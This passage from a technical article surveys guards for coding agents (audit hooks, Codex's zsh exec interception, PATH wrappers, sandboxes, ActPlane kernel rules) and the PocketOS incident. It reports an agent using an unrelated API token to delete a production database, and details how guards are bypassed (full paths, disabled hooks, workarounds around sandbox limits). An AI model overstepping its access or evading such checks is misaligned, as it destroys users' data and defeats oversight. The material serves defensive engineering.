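    shutil.rmtree(path, ignore_errors=True)
```

The script reads the folder from an environment variable and defaults to an empty string (the empty quotation marks) if the variable isn't set. Without that default, Python would stop with an error before deleting anything. Because of it, a misspelled variable name produces `/*`, as in Bash. `glob.glob` expands this into a list of top-level folders, and `shutil.rmtree` deletes them one by one.

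A simple hook could limit such deletions to the project:

```
import os, sys

def guard(event, args):
    if event == "shutil.rmtree":
        path = os.path.realpath(args[0])
        if not path.startswith("/home/dana/project/"):
            raise PermissionError("Outside the project: " + path)

sys.addaudithook(guard)
```

A harness can put this code in a module called `sitecustomize`, which Python loads at startup if it finds one. When `cleanup.py` tries to delete its first folder, say `/boot`, Python raises the event `shutil.rmtree` and calls the hook with that path. The hook raises an exception, and the script stops before deleting any files. Unlike Bash's trap, the hook receives the path itself, so it doesn't have to interpret any code or look up variables.

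The rule is too strict for everyday use. Python's standard library uses the same function to remove temporary folders, so the hook would interrupt many harmless programs until the developer added an exception. The rule also misses scripts that delete files one at a time with `os.remove`, which needs its own rule.

A rule for `os.remove` might have helped in the reported loss of 48,218 files. A hook could have followed the junctions to each file's real location and stopped the script at the first file in the live project. This assumes the script deleted files through Python's library, which the press accounts don't establish.

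Many scripts catch errors and continue, and they may catch the hook's exception too. The blocked deletion still doesn't happen, but the script may go on to a step that depends on it. To stop the script from continuing, a hook can end the process, just as a Bash guard should end the script.

When a Python script starts another program, the hook receives the program's name and arguments. If the script gives a shell the text `rm -rf "$BUILD_DIR"/*`, the hook receives that text before the shell expands it. On Unix, Python normally uses `sh` to run this text, so a guard that relies on `BASH_ENV` wouldn't load. The expanded path could therefore go unchecked even with both guards installed. The Python hook should treat the text as a new script and refuse it if a deletion's target is unknown.

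Dower's proposal also includes a hook for opening code files, which can close the check-to-use gap for those files. Python calls this hook when it is about to load code from a file. The hook can read the whole file into memory, inspect it and return that copy, so Python runs exactly the bytes that were inspected. The hook doesn't cover code that a script builds as text, so Dower recommends using it together with audit hooks.

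The events had no significant effect on speed in Dower's tests when no hooks were installed. Most benchmarks ran between 1.05 times faster and 1.05 times slower than before. Dower didn't measure how much a working hook slows a program, which depends on what the hook does.

### Sharing a process with the code

A check that runs in the same process as untrusted code works only as long as that code leaves the process intact. Python developer Dower writes that every past attempt to build a sandbox inside Python has failed, because a sandbox has to restrict functions that Python itself needs to work. Another Python developer, vstinner (2021), reported that a security contest challenge based on audit hooks had led to several reports to Python's security team. vstinner attributed these reports to a misunderstanding, since the audit hook design explicitly excludes sandboxes.

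A later warning in Python's official documentation, *Clarify in docs that sys.addaudithook is not for sandboxes*, states that malicious code can easily disable or bypass hooks added from Python, as the `sitecustomize` example does. At a minimum, developers have to add hooks that matter for security through Python's C API before Python starts, and remove modules that allow changes to arbitrary memory. Even then, *Auditing Hooks and Security Transparency for Python* (Dower and Heimes, 2019) describes the hooks as only "one piece of a complete security solution".

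An agent that follows planted instructions might disable a guard that runs inside the shell or language runtime, though a mistake such as a misspelled variable name won't. A defence against prompt injection therefore also needs a check outside that process.

Dower expects most organisations to use audit hooks for logging. He considers detecting an intruder more important than stopping one early, because a blocked attacker will usually switch to a method that is harder to detect. For an accidental deletion, prevention matters more, because a log can't restore the files.

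## Checking each program a script starts

Bash's trap and Python's audit hooks each work in a single language, but on Unix, scripts in any language start other programs through `execve`. In *execve interception*, a guard pauses each call, examines the program and its arguments, and allows or blocks the call. By then expansion is finished, so the guard doesn't have to interpret any code.

OpenAI built a version of this for Codex in February 2026. Codex's source code is public, and its developers attach a short explanation to each change.

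### From zsh to the policy server

OpenAI's version works inside zsh. A small patch adds a setting called `EXEC_WRAPPER` to the shell. When a script tells the patched zsh to start a program, the shell starts a *wrapper* instead and gives it the path and arguments of the requested program. According to OpenAI's README for *codex-shell-escalation*, the wrapper sends these to a policy server over a socket, a two-way connection between processes. The server returns one of three answers:

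| Answer | What happens |
|---|---|
| Run | The wrapper calls `execve` itself, and the program runs inside the sandbox |
| Escalate | The server runs the program outside the sandbox, connected to the same input and output, and returns its exit code to the wrapper |
| Deny | The wrapper prints an error and ends with exit code 1 |

An *exit code* is the number a program returns when it ends, and zero means success.

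This design is mainly meant to control which programs may leave the sandbox. If a script compiles some code and then downloads a package, the server can run the download outside the sandbox and keep the compiler inside. Without interception, Codex would have to make one decision for the whole script.

Lin's *feat(core): zsh exec bridge* introduced a socket between the wrapper and the server on 17 February. On 24 February, Bolin's *feat: run zsh fork shell tool via shell-escalation* replaced it with an already open connection that the wrapper inherits, which Bolin considered harder to tamper with.

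A system that can move programs out of the sandbox can also do so by mistake. Bolin's *fix: enforce sandbox envelope for zsh fork execution* corrected an error that could give commands broader file access than expected. Codex had been rebuilding the shell command instead of using the sandboxed version it had already prepared. A day later, Bolin's *feat: include sandbox config with escalation request* addressed a related problem. Approvals had been unable to carry the sandbox limits meant for the approved command, so some scripts could run without any sandbox.

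Users can also weaken the sandbox with their own rules. When an allow rule matches an intercepted command, Codex runs the command outside the sandbox, whereas a command that matches no rule normally stays inside. A developer who allowed `rm` to avoid repeated questions would let every intercepted `rm` command reach the whole home folder.

### Off by default

As of June 2026, Codex's feature list showed the interception setting, `shell_zsh_fork`, as off by default. The list also labeled it "under development", which OpenAI's *Codex manual* defines as "Not ready for use".

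In May, OpenAI began including the patched zsh in Codex's installation packages, but still used the option `--enable shell_zsh_fork` to test the packaged version. On 1 June, *feat: gate unified exec zsh fork composition* (bolinfest, 2026), from Bolin's GitHub account, added a way to combine interception with Codex's newer tool for running commands. According to OpenAI's *Configuration Reference*, this newer tool is the default except on Windows. The combination requires three separate settings so that companies can introduce each part when they choose. An automated review found that the draft ran commands in zsh even when the agent had requested Bash.

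OpenAI doesn't appear to have changed the default since then, but it updates Codex often, so developers should check their own version. A user who hasn't enabled interception still has the sandbox and the rules on declared commands.

### Identifying the program

To judge a program, the server has to determine which file will run. Suppose the server is running in `/home/dana`, and a script in `/home/dana/project` starts `./build.sh`. If the server looked for this file in its own folder, it would check `/home/dana/build.sh`, which might be a different script.

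Codex had this fault until Bolin (2026) corrected it in *fix: keep shell escalation exec paths absolute*. The wrapper now sends its working directory with each request, and the server uses it to make relative paths absolute as soon as the request arrives. Bolin also gave absolute paths their own data type, so the compiler rejects later code that uses an unresolved path.

Arguments can be relative too. Consider another way to write the cleanup:

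```
cd $BUILD_DIR
rm -rf *
```

If `BUILD_DIR` is empty and unquoted, the shell drops it from the line, and `cd` with no argument goes to the home folder. The wrapper then receives a command such as `rm -rf Documents Photos project`. These names look harmless unless the guard combines them with the working directory, `/home/dana`.

An absolute path can also prevent a rule from matching. A developer usually writes a rule for `git status`, but the shell finds the program and starts `/usr/bin/git`. Codex compared the two word by word, so the rule didn't apply, and a command that a rule was meant to forbid could have run. *core: adopt host_executable() rules in zsh-fork* (Bolin) fixes this with a separate entry, `host_executable`, that connects the name `git` to particular paths. Listing the paths keeps a script named `git` in the project folder from getting the same permissions as the real program,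 which could happen under the simpler approach of accepting any file with that name.

### Leaving the shell text alone

Agents often start a shell and pass it several commands as text, as in `bash -lc "git add . && rm -rf /"`. OpenAI explains that Codex splits such text into individual commands and applies its rules to each, but only when the text consists of plain words joined by simple operators. If the text contains a variable, a wildcard, a redirection or a loop, Codex treats the whole text as one argument of the shell. A rule for `rm` therefore wouldn't match `rm -rf "$BUILD_DIR"/*`, which contains a variable and a wildcard.

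Bolin kept this splitting disabled by default for intercepted commands. If a script starts `zsh -c "git add . && rm -rf build"`, the server first checks only the launch of `zsh`. It checks `git` and `rm` separately when the new shell is about to start them. This lets the server apply rules tied to a program's path, because the intercepted call contains the path of the program that will run, while the shell text contains only the name `git`. Waiting also avoids errors that occur when a guard interprets shell text differently from the shell.

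The programs a script starts can be checked only if the shell running that script has the patch. bolinfest (2026), in *runtime: prepend zsh fork bin dir to PATH*, describes how interception can fail. The patched zsh starts a Python program, which then starts a zsh script. The script's first line tells the system to find zsh through `PATH`, the list of folders where a shell looks for programs. If the system's own zsh comes first in that list, it runs the script without the patch. Codex now puts the patched zsh's folder first.

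Commands that escape interception this way stay inside the sandbox. They may fail there without Codex receiving a request for approval, but they don't gain any access.

### `cleanup.sh` under interception

The patched zsh wouldn't catch the mistake in `bash cleanup.sh`. It would intercept the start of Bash, but the server would receive the same command the harness already had. If the server allowed it, an ordinary Bash would run the script and start `rm` without going through the wrapper. In February, the README also described a patch for Bash, but by April it described only the one for zsh.

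Suppose, then, that the agent declares `zsh cleanup.sh`:

1. The patched zsh is about to start another copy of itself with the argument `cleanup.sh`. The server allows this.
2. The new shell loads `settings.env`, which sets `BULID_DIR`. This doesn't start a program, so the server receives no request.
3. The shell expands `"$BUILD_DIR"/*` to the folders at the top level of the disk and is about to start `rm`. The wrapper sends the server a request with this content:

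```
program:            /usr/bin/rm
arguments:          rm -rf /bin /boot /etc /home ...
working directory:  /home/dana/project
```

Neither the declared command nor the script body contained these targets. A simple rule could now catch the mistake:

```
judge(program, arguments, directory):
    if program is rm:
        for each target in arguments:
            path = absolute path of target, starting from directory
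            if path is not inside the project:
                return DENY
    return RUN
```

`/bin` is outside the project, so the server blocks `rm` before it starts. With the correct spelling, the targets would be files in `/home/dana/project/build`, and the rule would allow the deletion. The rule would also work on a folder name that comes from a nested command, because the shell runs the nested command before it starts `rm`. Bash's trap can't check such a name.

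Codex's published rules can't express this condition, because a rule for commands that start with `rm -rf` treats the build folder and the home folder the same way. A developer could set the rule to "prompt" and read the real targets before approving. Without any rule, `rm` would run inside the sandbox. A sandbox that limits writing to the project would protect Dana's photographs but not the project itself, which is inside `/home` and writable.

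### Actions that start no program

A wrapper has nothing to check when the shell or a running program does the work itself:

| What the script does | What the wrapper receives |
|---|---|
| `cd build` | Nothing, because `cd` is built into the shell |
| `> results.csv`, which empties the file | Nothing |
| `sort data.csv > data.csv` | `sort` and `data.csv`, but not the redirection |
| `python3 cleanup.py` | `python3` and the script's name |
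| `git clean -fd`, which deletes files that Git doesn't track | The command, but not the names of the files |

`echo` is both a shell built-in and a separate program. A plain `echo` command normally runs the built-in, which leaves no record in the wrapper. OpenAI's test of the patched shell, in *feat(shell-tool-mcp): add patched zsh build pipeline*, therefore runs `/bin/echo` and checks that the wrapper recorded it.

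The `sort` command is a common mistake when trying to sort a file in place. The shell sets up redirections before it starts the program, so it empties `data.csv` before `sort` can read it. The wrapper contacts the server only after that, so a refusal would come too late to save the data.

The wrapper also misses deletions made through Python's own library, which an audit hook could catch. If the script in the reported loss of 48,218 files deleted them this way, even a wrapper on every program start could not have blocked the deletions.

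OpenAI's patch also misses some commands because it is in the shell rather than the kernel. If a Python program starts `rm` directly, the Python program makes the `execve` call itself, and the patched zsh doesn't intercept the call.

### Wrappers in front of chosen tools

A developer can also put wrappers in front of a few dangerous programs and leave the shell unchanged. BlastShield's *Guard* does this for cloud tools such as Terraform, which creates and removes cloud servers, and kubectl, which controls clusters of machines running containers. When BlastShield starts an agent, it creates a temporary folder of small wrapper programs named `terraform`, `kubectl` and so on, and puts that folder at the front of `PATH`. A script that runs `terraform` by name then starts the wrapper.

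The wrapper looks up the subcommand in a list of read-only operations and blocks anything that isn't on it. It allows `terraform plan`, which shows proposed changes, and blocks `terraform apply`, which carries them out. It also allows `terraform state list` but blocks `terraform state rm`. When it blocks a command, it exits with code 1 and leaves the user to run the command outside the agent's session. A separate command, `blastshield-guard check`, shows the verdict for any command without running it.

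Checking each program as it starts suits cloud tools because the subcommand usually shows whether a command changes anything. It can also catch commands whose damage is hard to detect on the developer's own machine. For example, `terraform destroy` can remove a company's servers, but locally it may look like ordinary network traffic. BlastShield also uses macOS's sandbox, which can restrict files and processes but can't distinguish commands by their arguments.

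BlastShield's "read-only" lists allow some commands that make changes, such as `gh repo fork`, which creates a new copy of a project on GitHub, and `terraform init`, which downloads plugins and writes local files. These effects are minor, but a developer should review the lists before relying on them to be read-only.

The wrappers check only programs that are looked up through `PATH`. BlastShield acknowledges that running a tool by its full path avoids the check. A program that contacted the cloud service through a library would also avoid it. BlastShield calls the sandbox the "hard boundary" because it blocks access to cloud passwords and keys however the tool is started.

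The two designs cover different calls:

| Call | Patched zsh | BlastShield |
|---|---|---|
| `terraform destroy` in a zsh script that the patched shell runs | Yes | Yes |
| The same command in a Bash script | No | Yes |
| A Python program that starts `terraform` by name | No | Yes |
| `terraform` by its full path, in a zsh script that the patched shell runs | Yes | No |
| `rm` in a zsh script that the patched shell runs | Yes | No |

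BlastShield doesn't include a wrapper for `rm`, but a developer could write one with the rule on targets shown earlier. Bash would find it through `PATH` and pass it the expanded list of folders, so the wrapper would stop the original `bash cleanup.sh` without any change to the shell. It would miss scripts that call `rm` by its full path, `/bin/rm`, as some careful authors do to avoid aliases.

### One verdict per program

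Some accidents consist entirely of harmless steps. This loop is supposed to move a set of files into a folder:

```
for f in *.csv; do
    mv "$f" archive
done
```

The loop works if the folder `archive` exists. Otherwise, the first `mv` renames `2023.csv` to `archive`, the next replaces that file with `2024.csv`, and so on until only the last file is left. The wrapper receives calls such as `mv 2024.csv archive`, each an ordinary way to move or rename a file. To catch the mistake, the guard would have to check the disk before each call and find that `archive` is now a file, or keep a record of what the previous call did.

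Similarly, an early command may save a file of passwords in the project, `git add .` may include it in the next commit, and `git push` may publish it. The arguments of `git push` don't include file names. The server could record earlier calls and apply rules to sequences of them, as a guard in the operating system can, but Codex's prefix rules apply to each command separately.

Separate verdicts also increase the number of false alarms. Suppose a guard wrongly refuses a share *f* of harmless program starts, and a harmless script starts *n* programs. If the errors are independent, the chance that the guard interrupts the script at least once is

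```
1 − (1 − f)^n
```

CARE with its language model wrongly refused 0.91 per cent of harmless commands in its main test. At that rate, if errors were independent, a script that started 10 programs would have a 9 per cent chance of being interrupted, and one that started 50 would have a 37 per cent chance. Real errors aren't independent, because a guard that accepts one call to the compiler will probably accept the next hundred. Even so, a false-positive rate that seems low for declared commands may be too high for program starts.

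Requests for approval multiply in the same way. If a rule requires approval for `rm` and a loop deletes 300 files one at a time, the user may have to answer 300 requests. Some requests may not concern the agent's work, because zsh can run the user's own startup files before the agent's command, and these files start programs too. *feat(zsh-fork): update patch to support command origins* (owenlin0, 2026) proposed extending the patch to distinguish programs started by the startup files from those started by the agent's command, but OpenAI closed the proposal without merging it.

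### Scripts that stop halfway

If a guard blocks a program in the middle of a script, the earlier commands have already taken effect, whereas blocking a declared command stops it before anything has run. For example, a script might stop a web server, move the old version of the site away, copy the new version into place and start the server again. If the guard blocks the copy, neither version is in place. By default, the script continues and starts the server with no site to show.

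Codex's wrapper reports a refusal as a failure, which is safer than Bash's option of skipping a command. If the guard refuses the copy in `cp -r data /mnt/backup && rm -rf data`, the shell doesn't run the deletion. But if the two commands were on separate lines, the shell would delete the data anyway.

A pipeline can hide the failure. This command exports a database, compresses the result and then deletes the original:

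```
pg_dump shop | gzip > shop.sql.gz && dropdb shop
```

Suppose a script backs up a database by piping `pg_dump` into `gzip`, then runs `dropdb` if the pipeline succeeds. The guard blocks `pg_dump` because the database contains customers' addresses, but it has no rule for `dropdb`. `gzip` receives no data, writes a valid but empty archive and exits successfully. By default, the shell uses only the last program's exit code for the whole pipeline, so it runs `dropdb` and deletes the database. The `pipefail` option makes the pipeline fail if any program in it fails.

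`grep` also returns exit code 1 when it finds no matching text, so a script that searches a log for errors could take a refused search to mean that there were none. A guard could avoid these problems by ending the whole script after a refusal, as in the Bash example with `exit`, but this would not undo the steps that had already run.

The agent also needs an accurate account of what happened. One of OpenAI's tests uses a command that deletes `first.txt` and `second.txt`, with a separate approval for each deletion. If the user declines either one, Codex marks the whole command as declined. If the user approved the first deletion and declined the second, Codex would therefore mark the command "declined" even though `first.txt` was gone. An agent that concluded nothing had run might restart the script, which in the web server example would fail at the second step or move the wrong files. The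 harness should instead return a list of the programs that ran before the refusal, the one the guard refused and any that ran afterwards.

Checking the script body first reduces the number of refusals partway through a script, because the guard can reject an obviously forbidden command before the script starts. For the remaining cases, the harness can run the script on a copy of the project and replace the original only if every step succeeds. This protects only the files that were copied, so if the script has already stopped a server or sent a request to a cloud service, someone still has to repair the effects.

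## Enforcing rules on effects in the operating system

The kernel carries out the deletions and overwrites missed by a wrapper that checks programs only when they start. To remove a file, a program makes a system call such as `unlink` with the file's path, and the kernel either removes the file or returns an error. The kernel also works out which file the path leads to, so a guard in the kernel doesn't have to interpret variables, links or relative paths.

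### File, network and privilege limits

The simplest rules are the limits of a sandbox, which the harness sets before the agent starts. In *Permission Denied*, Davidovich, Amar and colleagues (2026) describe a strict sandbox that uses standard Linux features. It is part of Boundary-Bench, their software for testing coding agents under restrictions that companies commonly impose.

| Limit | What the agent can do | What a refused program receives |
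|---|---|---|
| Network | Reach 205 listed developer domains and the model vendor's own, through a proxy | Error 403 from the proxy, or a refused connection |
| Files | Write to the project, temporary folders and caches; everything else is read-only | EROFS ("read-only file system") |
| Privileges | Run as an ordinary user that can't become administrator | EPERM ("operation not permitted") |

Each process passes these limits to every process it starts. Bash inherits them from the harness, and `rm` inherits them from Bash, so they apply however deep in a chain of scripts a command is. Before each run, Boundary-Bench tries forbidden operations, including some from nested shells and child processes, and cancels the run if any of them succeeds. Developers could copy this test, because an agent still works normally when its sandbox fails to load, which makes the failure easy to miss.

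These limits would still let `rm` in the misspelled `cleanup.sh` delete the project's source code and Git history, because a writable folder allows deletion as well as editing.

The strict setting also lets programs read files anywhere. It stops them from changing Dana's saved passwords but not from reading them, so a team worried about theft would have to restrict reading too.

### What the limits cost an agent

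Davidovich and colleagues measured how much these restrictions interfere with an agent's work. They tested twelve models, each with a harness, on the 89 tasks of Terminal-Bench 2.1, which include compiling software and training a small model. Each agent attempted every task three times at three levels: with administrator rights and no restrictions, as an ordinary user, and under the strict setting. Nobody told the agents about the restrictions.

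All twelve did worse and cost more under the strict setting, but in different proportions:

| Model | Change in success rate (percentage points) | Change in cost (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Grok 4.5 | −7.1 | +167.3 |
| GPT-5.6 Luna | −18.0 | +16.0 |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | −18.3 | +21.4 |

These three include the smallest and largest changes on both measures. Seven of the 89 tasks require something that the strict setting forbids, so no agent could complete them. On the other 82 tasks, the success rate fell by 2.4 to 13.5 percentage points, and the average fell from 72.5 to 65.1 per cent.

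Removing administrator rights alone reduced the average to 66.9 per cent, and the remaining restrictions, mainly on files and the network, lowered it by only another 1.8 points. An agent on a developer's own computer usually runs as an ordinary user already, so the drop for a typical developer may be smaller.

Most of the damage was in 32 tasks whose published solution no longer worked under the strict setting, although another solution existed. On these, success fell from 70.3 to 54.5 per cent and cost rose to 2.59 times the original. On the 50 tasks whose published solution still worked, success hardly changed and cost rose by 14 per cent. A team can therefore estimate a sandbox's effect in advance by running existing build and test scripts inside it.

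The agents rarely gave up. Early stops rose only from 2.4 to 2.7 per cent of runs, while timeouts rose from 12.0 to 16.4 per cent. Davidovich and colleagues read 200 runs of two tasks under the strict setting and attributed the extra cost almost entirely to workarounds, such as building a blocked tool from its source code. Such persistence can get an agent past a pattern rule, but against a firm limit it mostly wastes money.

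Agents also repeated requests that couldn't succeed. Runs that hit the network limit averaged 10.5 refused connections. A bare 403 error doesn't show that the refusal is permanent, so a clear message might prevent some of these attempts, though the study didn't test one.

The results come from one benchmark with three attempts per task, so small differences between models mean little. Davidovich and colleagues measured how much the restrictions hinder the agents but did not test how much harm the sandbox prevents.

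### Rules that depend on earlier events

A sandbox limits which files and servers a program can use, but many of a project's rules are about what the agent does and in what order. To study how common such rules are, Zheng and colleagues, who built ActPlane, divided the agent instruction files of 64 popular GitHub projects into 2,116 statements. Language models labelled the statements, and people checked a sample of 100. Of the statements, 1,361 were *policies*, which require, forbid or set conditions on something the agent does.

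| What a guard has to check | Share of policies (%) | Example |
|---|---|---|
| The agent's reasoning or style | 17 | Explain a change before making it |
| The contents of a file | 38 | Prefer one way of declaring variables |
| One event | 29 | Never push to the main branch |
| Several events | 16 | Run all the tests before committing |

In principle, software can observe whether an agent follows 83 per cent of these policies. ActPlane could enforce the 607 that concern events (45 per cent), but not the 38 per cent that concern file contents, which it doesn't inspect.

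Policies about several events require the guard to keep a record of earlier events. They are a minority, but 81 per cent of the projects have at least one. Policies are also often vague, and only 26.4 per cent of all observable policies specify the commands and paths they apply to. "Run all the tests", for example, doesn't specify which command runs them, so Zheng and colleagues use an agent with knowledge of the project to turn its policies into exact rules.

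### How ActPlane checks a rule

ActPlane translates these rules for *eBPF*, a Linux feature that runs small programs inside the kernel when certain events occur. *Enforcement of In-Kernel Stateful Security Policies via eBPF* (Galletta, 2026) explains how eBPF works. Before a program runs, the kernel checks that it will finish and access only permitted memory, so a faulty rule can't crash or freeze the computer. The program can attach to a security hook, which runs before an operation and can refuse it, or to a *tracepoint*, which runs afterwards and can only observe. Older Linux filters such as seccomp and AppArmor check each request without keeping track of earlier ones, so they can block every connection to a port but not just those made after a private key is read.

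An ActPlane rule has one of three effects. `notify` sends the agent a message and lets the operation continue, `block` refuses the operation before it happens, and `kill` ends the process just after the operation. For deletions, `kill` would be too late to save the first file.

Suppose that Dana's project requires the tests to pass before any commit. In ActPlane's language, the rule could be:

```
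source AGENT = exec "codex"

rule commit-needs-tests:
    kill exec "git" "commit"
    if AGENT
    unless after exec "pytest" exits 0 since write "src/**"
    because "Run pytest, then commit again."
```

The first line gives the *label* `AGENT` to Codex's process, and every process that Codex starts inherits it. The rule ends any labelled process that starts `git` with the argument `commit`, unless `pytest`, which runs the tests, has succeeded since a file in `src` last changed.

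The agent now fixes a bug and puts the commit inside a script:

| Event | May the agent commit? |
|---|---|
| `pytest` runs and exits with code 0 | Yes |
| The agent edits `src/app.py` | No |
| The agent writes `release.sh`, which contains `git commit` | No |
| The agent declares `bash release.sh` | No, but starting Bash breaks no rule |
| Bash starts `git` with the argument `commit` | No, so ActPlane ends the process |

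ActPlane records the test run and the later edit, then recognises the commit when Git starts, so it doesn't need to read `release.sh`. It also records the rule's message for the harness to pass on to the model, so the agent can run the tests and try again. In Zheng and colleagues' measurements, ActPlane typically reported a forbidden program within 0.18 ms, including the time to launch the program, so Git should have no time to record the commit.

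The rule depends on details that are easy to get wrong. If the agent runs the tests as `python3 -m pytest`, the program that starts is Python rather than `pytest`, so ActPlane would wrongly stop the next commit. If the agent tests only one file, `pytest` can exit with code 0, and the rule would allow a commit that hasn't passed the full test suite.

### Following data and deletions

Labels can also follow data. A process that reads a labelled file acquires its label, and so does any file that the process then writes. This could help prevent an agent from accidentally committing and publishing a file of passwords. If Dana labels the password file, `git add` picks up the label when it reads the file and passes it to Git's records. `git push` would then pick up the label from those records, and a rule could block it from connecting to the network.

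ActPlane tracks whole files and processes, not individual pieces of data, and it doesn't remove labels automatically. Later Git commands would read the same records and acquire the label too, so pushes could remain blocked even after the developer removes the passwords from the commit. The author of a rule can clear its labels. The harness also needs an exception, because if Codex itself reads the password file, its process carries the label but still has to connect to the model's server.

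For `cleanup.sh`, a rule could allow deletions only in the build folder:

```
rule delete-build-output-only:
    block unlink "/home/dana/**"
    if AGENT
    unless target "/home/dana/project/build/**"
    because "Delete files only in build/. Check BUILD_DIR."
```

With the misspelled setting, the kernel would refuse to delete any file in Dana's home folder outside `build`, including the project's source code. The agent could still edit that code, which it couldn't do if the folder were read-only. But Git deletes files when it switches branches, and editors delete temporary copies, so the rule would need more exceptions. It also covers only deletion, so it wouldn't stop the agent from emptying a file with `>`, which counts as writing. The `mv` loop that overwrites one file with the next would probably run too, because Zheng and colleagues don't list renaming among the operations that ActPlane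 checks.

### ActPlane against other guards

Zheng and colleagues compared ActPlane with other guards on 38 of the 607 policies. For each policy, a model created two harmless sequences of actions and three that violated the policy, 190 in total. One violation was a direct tool call, one was inside a script, and one was behind a command that looked harmless. Another model wrote each guard's rules without seeing the sequences. The agent under test could take up to five more steps after the guard responded. A violation counted as correctly handled if the guard made the agent aware of it and the agent tried to comply.

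| Guard | Violations correctly handled (of 114) | Harmless sequences disturbed (of 76) |
|---|---|---|
| Language model that judges each tool call | 44 | 28 |
| Pattern rules on tool calls | 38 | 28 |
| FIDES, which tracks data between tool calls | 41 | 24 |
| ActPlane without explanations | 27 | 1 |
| ActPlane | 86 | 18 |

Zheng and colleagues summarise this as 2.0 to 3.2 times as many violations resolved. The 3.2 figure compares ActPlane with a version of itself that gives no explanations. Against the three other guards, the ratio is 2.0 to 2.3.

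ActPlane's lead also depends on the mix of violations. All the guards did about equally well on direct tool calls, and the lead came from the two thirds of violations that a tool call doesn't reveal. ActPlane would add much less for an agent that usually breaks rules through direct commands.

ActPlane detected about the same share of violations with the explanations as without them (77.2 and 75.4 per cent), but the explanations raised the share of detections after which the agent complied from 31.4 to 97.7 per cent. This suggests that the sandbox's bare error codes are a weakness, at least when the aim is to get an agent to follow a procedure.

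These numbers are weaker evidence that the rules prevent damage, because a detected violation may already have happened. When a model translated all 607 policies into rules, 66 per cent of the clauses only notified the agent. A notification is enough for a commit, which the agent can correct, but it doesn't restore deleted files.

ActPlane also disturbed 18 of the 76 harmless sequences, or 24 per cent, which would be too many for everyday work. Zheng and colleagues blame overly broad rules for 17 of them. The version without explanations disturbed only one, probably because it sends no message, so the agent never learns of a mistaken `notify`. After a model revised the rules using the 28 violations that ActPlane had failed to resolve, ActPlane handled 26 of them. The revised rules were tested only on those same cases, so the result doesn't show how well they would work on new ones.

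ActPlane's checks add little running time. With 32 rules loaded, they added 1.9 per cent to a typical agent session and 6.5 per cent to a build of the Linux kernel, which starts far more programs and opens far more files. The highest overhead was 8.4 per cent, with 100 rules loaded. No rule fired during these measurements, so they exclude the time an agent spends responding to a refusal.

### The test on 361 unsafe tasks

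In another test, Zheng and colleagues used 361 tasks from OpenAgentSafety, a benchmark of office and personal-assistant work in which completing the task requires doing something harmful, such as sending out passwords or wiping a system's settings. Before the agent started each task, a model read the task's description and wrote rules for it. Without ActPlane, the agent did something unsafe in 106 tasks. ActPlane stopped the agent in 78 of these, or 74 per cent. It also intervened in 16 per cent of the tasks that the agent had completed safely without it, or about 40 false alarms.

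The 74 per cent figure probably doesn't carry over to accidents. In this benchmark, the description often names the harmful action, so the model that writes the rules can forbid it. Dana's request to free some disk space mentions neither the home folder nor a misspelled variable. Someone would have to think of the danger beforehand to write a rule that protected the home folder.

Some of the 28 missed cases involved harmful messages or file contents. In others, the agent uploaded a file or changed a database inside a separate service, where ActPlane's checks didn't reach.

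### What remains for script inspection

The kernel can detect that a script wrote to a settings file but not whether it wrote the right value. ActPlane leaves file contents to other tools, so the 38 per cent of policies that concern contents still need a guard that reads the script body or the changed file.

A rule that names a program covers only that program. Zheng and colleagues acknowledge that a different Git client could make a commit without triggering a rule on `git`, although the kernel would still observe its writes and connections. This can happen without bad intent, for example when a development tool makes commits through a library. Rules about files and servers are more reliable than rules about program names, but they are harder to write because the rule writer has to know which files an operation changes.

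When the kernel blocks an operation, it can leave a script half finished, as a wrapper can, and it can't identify the faulty line. For `cleanup.sh`, a team could use the script check to find the unset variable early and a kernel rule to protect the home folder if the check misses it.

### The PocketOS deletion

The kernel controls only its own machine. On 24 April 2026, a coding agent used one request to the hosting provider Railway to delete the production database of PocketOS, which makes software for car-rental businesses. According to *An AI Agent Just Destroyed Our Production Data. It Confessed in Writing*, by PocketOS founder Jer Crane, the agent was Cursor running Claude Opus 4.6. It was working in *staging*, a copy of the system for testing, when it ran into a problem with its credentials and decided to fix the problem by deleting a *volume*, the storage that holds a database.

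The agent searched for an API token, a string that gives a program access to an online service, and found one in an unrelated file. The token, which PocketOS had created to manage its web addresses, also allowed deletions. The agent used `curl` to send Railway the instruction `volumeDelete` with the volume's identifier. Railway immediately deleted the volume and its backups without asking for confirmation. Crane says it took nine seconds.

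PocketOS first restored a three-month-old copy, and its customers spent Saturday without records of recent reservations. *'Rogue' AI agent from Cursor goes haywire, deletes company's entire database* (Leib, 2026) reports that both companies have since confirmed that Railway recovered the data. Crane announced this on Sunday and said that the recovery took 30 minutes once Railway's chief executive became involved.

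A guard on the agent's machine would have had little information for judging the deletion. A pattern rule could have matched the word `volumeDelete` in the declared command if someone had written one, but the identifier didn't show whether the volume belonged to staging or production. At the kernel level, the deletion was an encrypted connection to Railway, much like a harmless request. A network limit could have blocked Railway altogether, but an agent that manages services there needs access. One step earlier, the kernel could have prevented the agent from reading the file with the token, if PocketOS had known that the token was dangerous.

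### Narrow tokens, delayed deletion and separate backups

The service that receives such a request has to provide most of the protection against it. Railway could have refused the deletion if PocketOS's token had carried fewer rights, but the token covered the whole account. *Your AI wants to nuke your database. Guardrails fix that*, Abdelwahab's report on the incident for Railway, lists tokens for a whole account, one workspace, and one project or environment, as well as a login system for other companies' apps. Crane claims that Railway had no way to limit tokens. Abdelwahab says that narrower ones existed but admits that the website didn't make the choice clear.

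Their disagreement is partly about what "narrow" means. Railway's token levels mostly limit where a token works, while Crane also wants to limit what it can do. A token restricted to staging couldn't have deleted a production volume, but PocketOS may have needed its token to manage production web addresses. In that case, only a token limited to changing addresses would have prevented the loss.

Railway also blocks AI agents from deleting files on a volume through its command-line tool, according to its documentation. This wouldn't have stopped the PocketOS agent, which sent its request directly to the API.

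Delayed deletion works even when the token is too broad. Railway's website already kept deleted volumes for 48 hours, but deletion through the API was immediate and permanent, as an employee explained in *Postgress volume lost*, a forum thread about a volume that another customer had lost on 13 April. After the PocketOS incident, Railway extended the delay to the API, as it announced in *Undoable volume deletes, standard SSH, auto-deploy toggle* (2026). The service still stops working when its volume disappears, but the owner can restore the volume if someone notices within two days, which is likely for a busy production database but less so for an archive. The delay doesn't help if an agent deletes the records inside a database and leaves the volume in place.

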